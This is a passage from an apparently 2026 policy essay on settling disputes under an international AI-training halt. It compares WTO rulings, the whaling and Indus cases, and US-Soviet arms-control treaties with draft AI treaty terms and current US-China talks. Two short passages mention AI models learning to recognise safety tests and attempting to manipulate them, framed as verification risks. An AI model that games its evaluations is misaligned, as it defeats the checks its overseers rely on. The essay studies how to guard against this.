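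The ruling came too late to end the moratorium. WTO panels are supposed to take about six months, but this one began work in March 2004 and reported in September 2006. The American Society of International Law's *Biotech Products WTO Panel Report* describes repeated postponements. The EU had resumed approvals in 2004, so the panel made no recommendation about the general moratorium.

### Who must show that a breach is cured?

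Suppose an AI council suspends a company's permission to train large models because of poor security, and the company's government later announces that the problem is fixed. A WTO dispute over beef from hormone-treated cattle raised the same question of who decides whether a problem has been fixed. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals on points of law, ruled that the EU had banned the beef without an adequate risk assessment. The United States and Canada imposed retaliatory tariffs the following year.

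In 2003 the EU replaced the ban with a permanent ban on one hormone and a "provisional" ban on five others, and said this ended the breach. The tariffs stayed in place, and in November 2004 the EU complained about them. The United States argued in its *U.S. Oral Statement* (2008), published by the Office of the US Trade Representative, that the EU had merely repackaged the old ban.

The Appellate Body ruled in October 2008 that the EU could not end the tariffs simply by declaring that it had complied, and that the other side could not ignore the declaration and keep its tariffs indefinitely. Both sides had a duty to bring the disagreement promptly before a compliance panel, where the EU would have to describe its new measure clearly and explain how it corrected the original fault. According to *Suspensions*, a legal commentary on the case, nobody had previously settled how to handle such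 a dispute once sanctions were in place. Canada and the United States objected that the judges were making up rules and that the duty to start proceedings was a heavy burden for countries with few resources (WTO 2008).

The rule would suit an AI agreement. The government that wants a suspension lifted knows what its company has changed, so it should have to explain the change. A deadline for the challenge would stop a rival government from using an old breach to keep the company out of the market.

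The choice of experts also helped decide the case. Two of the six scientists the panel consulted about the hormones had taken part in evaluations by an international committee on food additives, and the EU's new risk assessment disputed that committee's conclusions. The panel was in effect asking them to judge criticism of their own work. The Appellate Body held that consulting them was unfair to the EU, without requiring proof that their answers had been biased.

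Canada and the United States also expressed concern about this finding. Frontier AI is a small field, so the best-qualified people will often have worked on the earlier assessment. A sensible rule would exclude anyone who helped produce the disputed finding or has a financial interest in the result, but allow those who have only published an opinion on AI risk. Judges could still question the excluded experts as witnesses for one side.

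The Appellate Body also thought the panel had gone too far into the science. A panel should check whether a government's risk assessment draws on respectable science, which may be a minority view, and whether the reasoning is coherent and supports the restriction. It should not decide whether the assessment is correct. Under that test, two governments can reach opposite conclusions and both be within the law. A court applying this test to METR's October review of Anthropic would probably accept either a vote to resume or a vote to hold.

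Because of the panel's errors, the Appellate Body could not determine whether the new ban was legal, almost four years after the EU had complained. In 2009 the two sides instead agreed that the EU would admit more hormone-free beef and the United States would reduce its tariffs in stages.

### Appeals without judges

The United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has lacked the three judges it needs to hear an appeal since December 2019. A losing government can therefore escape a panel's ruling by appealing, even though the reverse consensus rule took away its power to veto the ruling.

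In 2020 the EU, China and a number of other WTO members agreed on an interim substitute for the WTO's Appellate Body. Three arbitrators from a standing pool of ten hear each appeal and aim to decide it within 90 days. In 2025 they decided a dispute between the EU and China over patent lawsuits. The arrangement applies only between governments that have joined it, and the United States has not. A similar voluntary arrangement would not be enough for an AI agreement if the country with the leading AI companies stayed out. It would be safer for a panel's ruling to take effect during an appeal, or to become final if no appeal judges were available within a fixed time.

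### Reasonable for its stated aims

Australia sued Japan at the International Court of Justice in May 2010. Both countries had made general declarations accepting the court's authority. Japan's Antarctic programme planned to take about 850 minke, 50 fin and 50 humpback whales a year under the whaling treaty's exemption for killing whales "for purposes of scientific research". Australia said the programme was actually commercial whaling.

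The judges asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives, which included monitoring the Antarctic ecosystem and modelling competition between whale species. They did not try to establish Japan's real motive or decide whether the research was good science.

To apply this test, the court had to look closely at the numbers. Japan had roughly doubled the minke sample of its previous programme and had hardly studied whether non-lethal methods could supply some of the data. The programme always caught far fewer whales than planned. In its first seven seasons it killed 18 fin whales and no humpbacks, and by the end it was taking a small fraction of its minke quota. Japan maintained that the research could still succeed with such small catches, which made it hard to see why it had needed 850 minke whales. After some 3,600 minke whales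 had died, Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, based on nine whales. Even Japan's own expert witness, the Norwegian scientist Lars Walløe, told the court that the explanations of the sample sizes had not always been clear.

In March 2014 the court ruled by 12 votes to 4 that the programme was not "for purposes of scientific research" and ordered Japan to revoke its permits. One of the dissenters, the Japanese judge Hisashi Owada, thought the majority had in effect substituted its own assessment of the research for Japan's. Such a test does carry that risk, because it's difficult to say that a sample is unreasonably large without some view of how large it should be. But the majority relied mostly on gaps and contradictions in Japan's own explanations, which judges can identify without being biologists.

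Arbitrators could apply a similar test to a research exception in an AI halt. If a company asked to exceed the ceiling for safety research, they could ask why the experiment needed 10²⁵ FLOP rather than 10²⁴, whether the company had tried smaller models, and what it had published after its last exemption. If it had used that exemption mainly to build a product, the arbitrators could probably tell from the answers, without anyone having to prove what its executives intended.

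Japan called off its next Antarctic hunt, but in October 2015 it excluded disputes over marine life from its acceptance of the World Court's authority, so Australia could not easily sue again. At the end of that year, Japan began a new programme with an annual quota of 333 minke whales.

### The Indus: an engineer or a court?

The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 divides six rivers between India and Pakistan. India may build hydroelectric plants on the three western rivers before they flow into Pakistan, but the treaty limits the plants' design because large reservoirs would let India withhold water or release it suddenly. A joint commission considers complaints first. After that, a neutral expert decides "differences" on a list of technical matters, and a court of arbitration decides "disputes" (Sanan, *The Indus Waters Treaty*, 2025).

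In August 2016 Pakistan asked for a court to rule on two Indian plants, Kishenganga and Ratle. India then asked for a neutral expert to rule on questions that the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders an Award on Issues of General Interpretation* (2025) describes as essentially identical to some of Pakistan's. The World Bank, which has a role in appointing both the court and the expert, paused the two requests for more than five years and then let them proceed.

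The choice between a neutral expert and a court mattered because an expert's decision binds the two countries for one particular plant, whereas a court's interpretation also controls later experts and courts. Pakistan wanted a court to set the "rules of the game" for all India's future plants. Each side also had reason to expect a better result from the body it chose. In 2007 a neutral expert had interpreted the treaty in light of modern engineering practice, which suited India, and in 2013 a court had taken a stricter view.

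The limit on water storage shows how hard it is to separate engineering from law. The treaty allows a plant to store up to twice the volume it needs to generate a steady minimum of power. For example, a simplified plant on a river flowing at 100 cubic metres per second needs no storage if it runs evenly all day. If it runs only half the day, at double the flow, it must store 12 hours of water, or 4.3 million cubic metres, and the limit becomes 8.6 million. An engineer can calculate these volumes, but somebody has to decide which operating schedule India may assume. The court ruled in May 2026 that the schedule must be "realistic, well-founded, and defensible" and must reflect how India will actually run the plant, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders Award Concerning Maximum Pondage* (2026).

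The neutral expert, the French engineer Michel Lino, decided in January 2025 that he could interpret the treaty where his technical questions required it. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Neutral Expert Issues Decision on Certain Issues Pertaining to his Competence* (2025) records that he saw no reason to wait for the court, which had already upheld its own authority in 2023. The treaty let two bodies work on overlapping questions, and neither could make the other stop. Complaints under an AI agreement will usually combine technical questions, such as whether a test catches 95% of misaligned models, with legal ones, such as whether 95% counts as "reliable". The agreement should send every complaint to a single body that includes scientists and lawyers, or at least let one person assign each question within a few days.

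In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and said it would hold the Indus Waters Treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan "credibly and irrevocably abjures its support for cross-border terrorism". India thus set a condition for resuming the treaty, and it alone judges whether Pakistan has met it.

India had never taken part in the court's proceedings, and it now withdrew from the expert's proceedings, which it had started itself. In June 2025, the court ruled that one side cannot stop a case that has already begun, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders a Supplemental Award on Competence* (2025). Lino, the expert, also refused to suspend his work, because that would give one party "the ability unilaterally to decide when the proceedings are to stop and resume".

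India continued building the Ratle dam. Pakistan had asked Lino to seek a promise from India to delay part of the concreting, but he concluded that the treaty did not empower him to do so. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Developments since the Issuance of the Decision on Competence* (2026) reports that he warned India it might have to modify finished work if he ruled against the design. Pakistan then turned to the court.

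On 31 August 2026 the court ruled unanimously that India's suspension had no legal effect. ThePrint's *Indus Waters Treaty & Hague ruling* (2026) reports the court's reasoning that the treaty can end only by agreement between the two countries, and that even if Pakistan had sponsored terrorism, that would not be a material breach of a treaty about water. The court also forbade India to pour concrete above certain levels on the dam wall and the power intake, because Pakistan had shown that its objections were plausible and tearing out reinforced concrete later would be extremely difficult and costly. The restrictions last until 90 days after Lino's final decision, which is due in July 2027 (Ahmed and Saaliq, *Hague arbitration panel says India must honor water-sharing treaty with Pakistan*, 2026).

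India calls the court illegally constituted and says its rulings "will have no effect" on Indian projects, according to The Hitavada's *India rejects IWT ‘award’ by ‘illegal’ Court of Arbitration* (2026). The court replies that India consented when it ratified the treaty. Krishnan's *India rejects Hague ruling on Indus waters* (2026) quotes the Pakistani analyst Ayesha Siddiqa, who doubts that anyone can implement the ruling but thinks it gives Pakistan "a moral edge". That may influence other governments, but so far it has not changed India's position.

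### Should judges decide on AI safety?

Supporters of judicial review can say that a government that trusts neither its rival nor the technical body might still trust a neutral panel, and that losing a case is less humiliating than backing down. Judges must also give reasons for their decisions, which makes it harder to hide a commercial motive behind a safety objection. The most obvious argument against judicial review is that it is slow.

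| Dispute | From complaint to ruling | What happened in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Biotech approvals | 3 years | The EU ended the moratorium |
| Tariffs over hormones | 4 years | The tariffs stayed in force |
| Antarctic whaling | 4 years | Japan kept whaling |
| Ratle dam design | 11 years, if the expert decides in July 2027 | India kept building |

Several generations of AI models could appear in four years. Some of the delay is avoidable, since the World Bank's pause took up about half of the time in the Ratle case, and an AI treaty could set a deadline of 60 or 90 days. But deadlines slip, as the biotech panel's did, so the treaty should also let arbitrators freeze the situation while they work, a power Lino lacked. This matters because a company that loses the case can delete its model, but nobody can recall copies that thieves or rival governments have already taken.

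A short freeze does little harm by comparison. The eager government in the earlier example considered a catastrophe 20 times as bad as a mistaken hold, and a year's delay only a tenth as bad as one. By those figures, a 30-day freeze is worthwhile even for that government if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 0.04 percentage points. The freeze should not be automatic, though, or a government could obtain one delay after another by filing weak complaints. Arbitrators could decide within two weeks whether to order a freeze, using the Indus court's test of whether the objection is plausible and the harm would be hard to undo.

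Secrecy is a harder problem. WTO panels send the parties a confidential draft of their report, and the American Society of International Law notes that these drafts frequently become public. A leaked description of an AI training method could help every competitor. If a government withholds the evidence, judges may have to rule without it. The Indus court could visit a plant in Pakistan but not the two Indian plants in dispute, which only Lino had inspected. A tribunal for AI disputes could let inspectors with security clearance examine the model and answer the judges' questions under oath, though the judges would then depend on people whose work they were supposed to check. It could also rule that a government that refuses access has failed to prove its case.

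Judges also know less about AI than the inspectors do. Suppose that inspectors reach the right conclusion 95% of the time when they follow the agreed procedure and 50% of the time when they don't, and that they break the procedure in 10% of cases. They are then right 90.5% of the time. If a court catches every breach and sends the case back to be done properly, accuracy rises to 95%. If the court instead decides every case afresh, accuracy falls to the judges' own rate, say 75%. Deciding cases afresh makes sense only if judges assess AI better than inspectors do, and if a treaty's drafters expect that, they should appoint the judges as inspectors.

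Great powers rarely let foreign judges decide matters of security. When the World Court agreed in 1984 to hear Nicaragua's complaint about American support for armed rebels, the United States left the case and later withdrew its general acceptance of the court's authority. China refused to take part in an arbitration over the South China Sea and rejected the award in 2016. Yet both countries have defended themselves in dozens of WTO cases and have often changed their policies after losing. They also won some of the cases they brought, and the stakes in any one dispute were modest. Arbitration over whether a company installed the required locks, or whether an inspector had a conflict of interest, would be more like a trade case. But neither government is likely to accept an arbitrator's ruling that its rival may build a superintelligence.

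The judges would have no good basis for such a ruling anyway, since testimony about a model cannot establish how much risk is acceptable. They could instead enforce a threshold that governments had already chosen. To do so, they would check that the inspectors applied it, considered the evidence on both sides and explained their conclusion.

Procedural review also has a serious weakness, because inspectors can correctly follow a procedure that relies on a bad test. If models have learned to recognise the test, a court that checks only whether inspectors ran it correctly will approve a worthless result. Drafters can reduce this risk by requiring inspectors to answer any credible evidence that a test no longer works before they issue a finding. A government that found such a flaw could then ask the court to send the finding back, and the judges would only need to decide whether the inspectors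 had given a real answer.

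## Consultation between rivals, and withdrawal when it fails

Under the main nuclear arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, a side that suspected the other of cheating could raise the matter in a joint commission, where delegations from the two governments met in private and neither could outvote the other. The treaties gave no role to judges or arbitrators, so if the talks failed, the complaining side could put up with the breach, respond in kind or withdraw. An AI agreement between the United States and China would probably work in much the same way, at least for the questions that matter most to them.

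### A radar in the wrong place

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. Each side feared that the other might attack first if it could shoot down most of a retaliatory strike. A nationwide defence needs large radars to guide its interceptors, and these take years to build, so the treaty restricted where they could be built. Any new early-warning radar had to be on the edge of the country and face outwards, so that it could detect an attack but would be of little use for defending the interior.

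Complaints went to the Standing Consultative Commission, which met at least twice a year. It had some success in the 1970s. The Soviet Union stopped using an air-defence radar during missile tests after the United States objected. The United States changed the shelters over some of its missile silos after the Soviet Union complained that they blocked its satellites' view.

In 1983 American satellites found a very large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It stood about 750 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east, across thousands of kilometres of Soviet territory. When the United States raised it in the commission that autumn, the Soviet side replied that the radar would track objects in space, which the treaty allowed anywhere. The Americans answered that it looked almost identical to known early-warning radars and was poorly aimed for tracking satellites.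 The Soviet Union made its own complaint about new American radars in Greenland and Britain.

Neither side changed its position for years. By 1985 the Reagan administration had formally called the radar a violation, but the United States stayed in the treaty. In September 1987 the Soviet government let three members of Congress walk through the unfinished building, and the following month it halted construction. At a review of the treaty in August 1988, the United States demanded that the radar be dismantled and said it would not conclude a new treaty on strategic weapons while the radar stood. Mikhail Gorbachev offered to convert it into an international space research centre, but the Americans insisted on demolition. In September 1989 Moscow agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions, and in October the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the radar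 had violated the treaty.

### A missile with a disputed range

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two sides destroyed nearly 2,700 of them and inspected each other's sites until the treaty's inspection period ended in 2001. In 2013 the United States told Russia that it suspected a breach, but neither side still had the right to visit the other's bases or factories.

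The Obama administration made the accusation public in July 2014. Russia denied it and said the United States had not identified the missile in question. The treaty's commission, which had not met for more than a decade, discussed the matter in 2016 and 2017. In late 2017 the United States publicly named the missile as the 9M729. Russia then acknowledged that the missile existed but said it complied with the treaty.

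Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, explained the American case in November 2018. The treaty let either side test a missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land, at any range. According to Coats, Russia first fired the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well beyond 500 kilometres, then from a mobile launcher over shorter distances. Each test could look lawful by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile ground-launched missile with a banned range.

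In January 2019 Russia displayed a launcher and a missile canister near Moscow and gave the missile's maximum range as 480 kilometres. American officials did not attend, because nobody can tell how far a missile flies by looking at its canister. Russia in turn complained that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. The United States denied this, but two weeks after the treaty ended it tested a cruise missile from a launcher of the same family.

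The United States gave six months' notice in February 2019 and left the treaty in August. Russia said at the time that it would not be the first to deploy the missiles the treaty had banned. Scher and colleagues note that in 2025 Russia announced it would no longer abide by the treaty's limits.

### Why the radar came down and the missile stayed

The evidence was better in the radar case. Satellites could photograph the building, nobody could move it, and the violation lay mostly in its location. Satellites could not show the range of the 9M729 missile, and the Americans were reluctant to reveal how they knew about the tests. But the better evidence did not settle the radar dispute quickly, and the Soviet Union defended the radar for six years.

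Political change seems to explain the timing better. Gorbachev took power in 1985 and wanted better relations with the West, and Shevardnadze could blame the radar on an earlier leadership. Vladimir Putin dominated Russian politics throughout the missile dispute, so any admission would have implicated his own government.

The value of the treaties had also changed. In the 1980s the Soviet Union badly wanted to keep the ABM Treaty, which restrained President Reagan's plans for a missile shield, and to get the new treaty on strategic weapons that the Americans were withholding. Giving up a half-built radar was a small concession for both. By 2018 neither side was so attached to the INF Treaty. Russian leaders had complained for more than a decade that other countries near Russia could have missiles that Russia could not. American commanders had the same complaint about China, which had never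 joined. The head of US forces in the Pacific told Congress in 2017 that about 95% of China's land-based missiles would have violated the treaty.

Two cases are not enough to distinguish between these explanations, because the evidence, the leaders and the stakes all differed. But the later history of the ABM Treaty suggests that what each government still hoped to gain from the treaty mattered more than whether the other was complying. The treaty survived a flagrant breach in the 1980s. The United States then left it in 2002 without accusing Russia of any breach, because the Bush administration wanted to build defences that the treaty prohibited.

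An AI agreement would produce disputes of both kinds. A big data centre is like the radar, because satellites can find it and its owner cannot easily move it. The size of a training run inside it is like the missile's range, because checking it depends on records that the accused state holds. A dispute over whether a model is safe enough to justify a higher ceiling would be harder than either, because both governments might have all the records and still disagree.

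### Who decides what is extraordinary?

Arms control treaties usually let a state withdraw if "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The ABM and INF treaties had such a clause, which required six months' notice, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has one that requires three months' notice. The notice must describe the events, but the state itself "decides" whether they have occurred, and no court or council has to agree.

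The United States used the clause in December 2001 to leave the ABM Treaty. It said in its notice that hostile states and terrorists were seeking weapons of mass destruction, and that some of those states were also developing long-range missiles. Putin called the decision a mistake but did not claim it was illegal. Russia responded by abandoning START II, another treaty on strategic weapons, the day after the withdrawal took effect.

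North Korea's use of the same words was more controversial. In early 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency asked to inspect two suspect sites, after its findings about North Korea's plutonium did not match the country's declaration. On 12 March North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT, citing American military exercises with South Korea and the agency's demands. Britain, Russia and the United States, the treaty's depositaries, questioned whether these were extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject, but they had no power to reject the notice. North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, after talks with the United States and one day before it would have taken effect.

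In January 2003 North Korea ended the suspension and declared that it would leave the treaty the next day, saying it had already served all but one day of its notice. Critics replied that a new withdrawal required another three months' notice. The other parties never formally settled the matter, and Finke writes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions and demanded that it retract its withdrawal, without success.

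The dispute over the single day could easily recur under an AI agreement. Under a four-month notice period, a government could serve all but the last day, suspend the notice in return for some concession, and for years afterward be able to leave on one day's notice. Drafters can prevent this by stating that a suspended notice lapses and that any new notice must run the full four months.

Leaving out an exit clause would not solve the problem of who decides. As Finke explains, the general law of treaties still lets a state leave if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A state may also invoke a fundamental change of circumstances, but only one that the parties did not foresee. Finke gives one likely example: a country outside the agreement gains a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the signatories. This argument might well fail in court, because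 the danger from outsiders comes up in almost every proposal for a halt, and the signatories could hardly claim not to have foreseen it. A state that wants to be able to respond to an outsider therefore needs an express right to leave.

Such a right also limits all the agreement's rules on resumption. A government that believes the safety condition has been met, but cannot persuade its rival to vote for a higher ceiling, could declare that the continued halt jeopardises its supreme interests. It might cite lost growth, or diseases that better AI could have cured, and nobody would have the authority to rule that these are not extraordinary events. Japan was at least as free to withdraw when it left the whaling commission to resume commercial whaling, and the other members could only complain.

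### How New START ended

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, ended without either side using the withdrawal clause. It took effect in 2011 and capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads. The two governments stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to let them restart, saying that sanctions and travel restrictions put its inspectors at a disadvantage. The treaty's consultative commission was due to discuss this in Cairo that November, but Russia called off the meeting. Russian officials linked the decision to American support for Ukraine.

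In February 2023 Putin announced that Russia was suspending the New START treaty, although it said it would respect the limits on warheads. The treaty had no provision for suspension, and the United States called the step legally invalid and withheld its own data in response. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 because the parties had already used the single five-year extension it allowed. Putin had offered in September 2025 to observe the limits for another year if the United States did too, but the two countries reached no agreement before the treaty expired.

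A consultative commission therefore needs some protection against boycotts. The Russians stayed away because of a war that had nothing to do with counting warheads, not because they objected to Cairo itself. An AI agreement could specify that if one side refuses to attend, the other may take its unanswered complaint straight to the next stage. The MIRI draft has deadlines that could serve this purpose, though its next stage also has problems.

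### Five days to explain a data centre

Under the draft's article on disputes, any party may notify another of a concern, with copies to the Director-General and the council. The accused state must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. Scher and colleagues borrowed much of the procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for clarification. They chose a shorter period because digital developments spread quickly, and they suggest it might have to be shorter still.

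A large cluster could pass the ceiling of 10²⁴ operations before the five-day deadline for the accused state to explain itself. At the rate assumed earlier, 10,000 chips complete about 3.5 × 10²³ operations a day, so they would pass the ceiling on the third day. The deadline makes more sense for a slower activity, such as building a secret data centre or moving chips out of a monitored one.

If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the complaining state can ask the council to help adjudicate. The council may have the technical body gather documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. If the council determines that a state broke the agreement, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions, which can include sabotage and military strikes. The article sets no deadline for any of these steps.

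The more serious problem is that the council begins with only two members, and one of them will usually be the accused. Suppose American intelligence reports a hidden cluster in western China. The United States can request a challenge inspection, but the council must approve it by consensus, so China can refuse. If China agrees, it must open the site within 24 hours, but the inspectors also need its approval. A finding that China had broken the agreement would need China's vote as well, and this would be true even under majority rule, because a majority of a two-member council is both members.

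*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is worded very similarly but has a different council. The permanent members of the UN Security Council hold five of the council's 15 seats, and other states elected for two years hold the rest. A simple majority can approve a challenge inspection, so neither the United States nor China could block one alone. This is a much better way to establish facts, but it is much harder to imagine either government accepting it, since eight other countries could vote to send inspectors to one of its most secret sites.

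The two-member version relies more on what each power can find out for itself. The technical body must give both governments all the information it receives, unfiltered, and each government does its own verification with help from its intelligence services. Neither may interfere with the other's satellites or hide activities from them. Similar rules protected the satellites that found the Krasnoyarsk radar. Such rules would have done less to settle the dispute over the 9M729 missile, because the accuser withheld some of its evidence and the accused didn't believe the evidence it was shown. The draft's article on disputes doesn't require a complaining state to disclose its evidence.

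A government that fails to get an inspection may still take Protective Actions without the council's prior approval if it has "credible evidence" that someone is working towards superintelligence in breach of the agreement. Under the draft, sanctions and similar measures should come first unless time is short. The council reviews each action afterwards, but the state that took it would sit on the council and could presumably block any criticism. Scher and colleagues hope that the deadlines are short enough for governments to wait for a ruling before they act. But a council of two may never reach a ruling, and a government that expects this has less reason to wait.

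The draft has a more promising rule for declared data centres. If the technical body concludes that it can't verify what the chips are doing, their owner must switch them off, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off. The accused state then has a reason to explain itself quickly, because it loses the use of the chips in the meantime. A similar rule for suspected sites might let a state choose between admitting inspectors and proving that it has cut the power. That rule would need a penalty for false alarms, or each side could use invented suspicions to shut down the other's data centres.

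### Four months' notice or twelve

The MIRI draft and Finke disagree about how quickly a state should be able to leave. Finke recommends four months' notice, based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the ceiling and starts building a data centre for them. The signatories need to be able to stay ahead of that country. As cited earlier, construction takes 12 months in the fastest current plans and took about four in the fastest case so far, so leaving should take no more than four months. Only about 28% of the 86 international agreements in a 2010 study by Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau have notice periods that short.

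Scher and colleagues want states to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing, as in the Outer Space Treaty. They fear that a government would leave to race for superintelligence and that others would follow. During those 12 months, the departing state would have to work with the technical body to certify that it will be unable to train or run dangerous systems. It would have to remove from its territory, or permanently disable, its equipment for making advanced chips and every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues concede that these requirements go beyond what they could readily find in earlier treaties.

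The following table assumes that a signatory spots the outsider's building site on the first day and gives notice at once.

| Notice period | Outsider builds in 4 months | Outsider builds in 12 months | Warning for the other signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (NPT) | Free 1 month before completion | Free 9 months before | 3 months |
| 4 months (Finke) | Free on completion | Free 8 months before | 4 months |
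| 6 months (ABM, INF) | Bound for 2 months after | Free 6 months before | 6 months |
| 12 months (MIRI draft) | Bound for 8 months after | Free on completion | 12 months |

Under the MIRI draft, a state facing a fast outsider would be bound by the halt for eight months after the outsider could start training. It would also have spent that time giving up its chips, so it would leave in a weaker position against the outsider. Scher and colleagues would answer that the signatories should deal with the outsider together, through pressure or, if necessary, force, and that nobody should respond to one dangerous project by starting another. This position is consistent, but a government would have to trust its partners to act in time.

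Finke's period exposes the other signatories to a breakout, in which a state prepares while still inside the agreement and starts racing as soon as it leaves. The draft lets countries keep using existing AI in monitored data centres, so a departing state with four months' notice and no duty to hand anything over could have its chips ready on the day its withdrawal took effect. With 100,000 of the chips in the earlier example, it would complete 10²⁵ operations, ten times the ceiling, in about three days. Its rivals would have almost no warning beyond the four months' notice, during which they could perhaps impose sanctions, negotiate or serve notice themselves, but could hardly build much.

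Both sets of numbers depend on the ceiling. Finke assumes that a training run at the limit needs about as much computing power as one large American data centre provides for a frontier model. The MIRI ceiling is far lower. A thousand chips of the kind in the example would reach 10²⁴ operations in 29 days, and an outsider could probably install them in an existing building. At that ceiling, even four months would be too slow to stay ahead of an outsider starting from nothing. Construction times would be a useful guide only if the threat were a much larger project.

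The two dangers do not need the same notice period. A state that leaves because of an outsider could point to a building site or a shipment of chips, and the technical body could try to confirm it. If it succeeded, a short notice period could apply, and the other signatories could be released at the same time so that nobody gained an advantage over them. Without confirmation, the departing state would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender its chips. But the best evidence of a foreign project may come from spies, and a government that refuses to share it would have to wait the full year.

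A great power determined to race also probably wouldn't hand over its chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea, and the United States and China would be far harder to punish. They mention several ways to make leaving physically difficult, though the draft itself includes none of them. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's clusters that let either side shut them down permanently. New chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working, or both powers could keep their main clusters in third countries that would seize them if one left. Giving a rival a permanent shutdown switch would be frightening, since the rival could use it in a crisis over Taiwan as easily as in a dispute over AI. Chips that need regular approval seem less dangerous, because the rival could renew its approval after the crisis.

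### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The current talks between the United States and China fall far short of these arrangements. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed to a new round of AI safety talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Former American officials defended the talks as a source of insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities. That is a fair argument for talking, though Chinese officials can presumably make the same argument about insight into the United States.

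At the Washington summit in September, the US and Chinese governments established a regular dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. In the statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese government called it the AI Dialogue. The difference is harmless while the governments only exchange views, but under a treaty that restricted "superintelligence", they would have to know whether the word meant all AI or only systems that outperform humans.

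Describing American aims on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). When Trump agreed to the alert channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to the same report. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). A week after Bessent spoke, the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

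Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to always involve humans in military decisions that use AI, and not to begin any major military operation without a human involved. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how this will work. The agreement would be very difficult to verify, because even an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is involved in some sense.

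That same week the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports Bessent's view that American labs must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, with tariffs among the main unresolved issues.

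Scher and colleagues sketch a hypothetical six-stage path to their agreement. It begins with joint declarations by the heads of state and continues with secure channels between officials, confidential disclosures about powerful systems and advance notice of large training runs. Binding limits come only in the third stage. The declaration on military AI and the incident channel would fit into the first two stages, but the governments have not announced any disclosures or advance notice. The incident channel is meant to warn the other side that something has gone wrong, whereas the consultative commissions compared each side's conduct with limits that both had accepted, and so far there are no such limits on AI.

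Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, suggests that the two governments could start by agreeing in advance on warning signs that would make both slow down, rather than bargaining over how fast AI may advance. Her examples include AI systems doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, and unusual jumps in the use of computing power. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be detectable and its consequences serious enough that keeping the agreement is the better choice.

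The incident channel could be an easy way to try this out. If the governments agreed on a short list of warning signs, each would soon learn whether the other reported them promptly and answered questions about them. But most of the proposed signs appear inside companies, where foreign satellites can't see them, so a government could hide one more easily than it could hide a radar. Both sides would have to let someone inspect the companies, and the American and Chinese governments have not yet agreed even to tell each other when a large training run begins.

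## Partial resumption and renewed restrictions

A government that comes to think the training ceiling has risen too far needs a way to lower it while the agreement still binds everyone, because withdrawing would free that government without slowing the others. If it can count on having a way to lower the ceiling, it also has less reason to oppose raising it.

The cautious government in the earlier example put p, the chance that development is unsafe, at 2%, but would resume only below about 0.1%, because it considered a mistaken resumption (L) 1,000 times as bad as a mistaken hold (D). Now let q be the probability that the parties notice a mistaken resumption and reverse it before the catastrophe. If an aborted attempt costs little, only the remaining share of the danger, 1 − q, counts, and the government should resume when

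p < D/(D + (1 − q)L).

The threshold rises to about 1% when q is 90% and to about 9% when q is 99%. If p is 2%, the cautious government would agree to resume if q were above about 95%, even without new evidence of safety.

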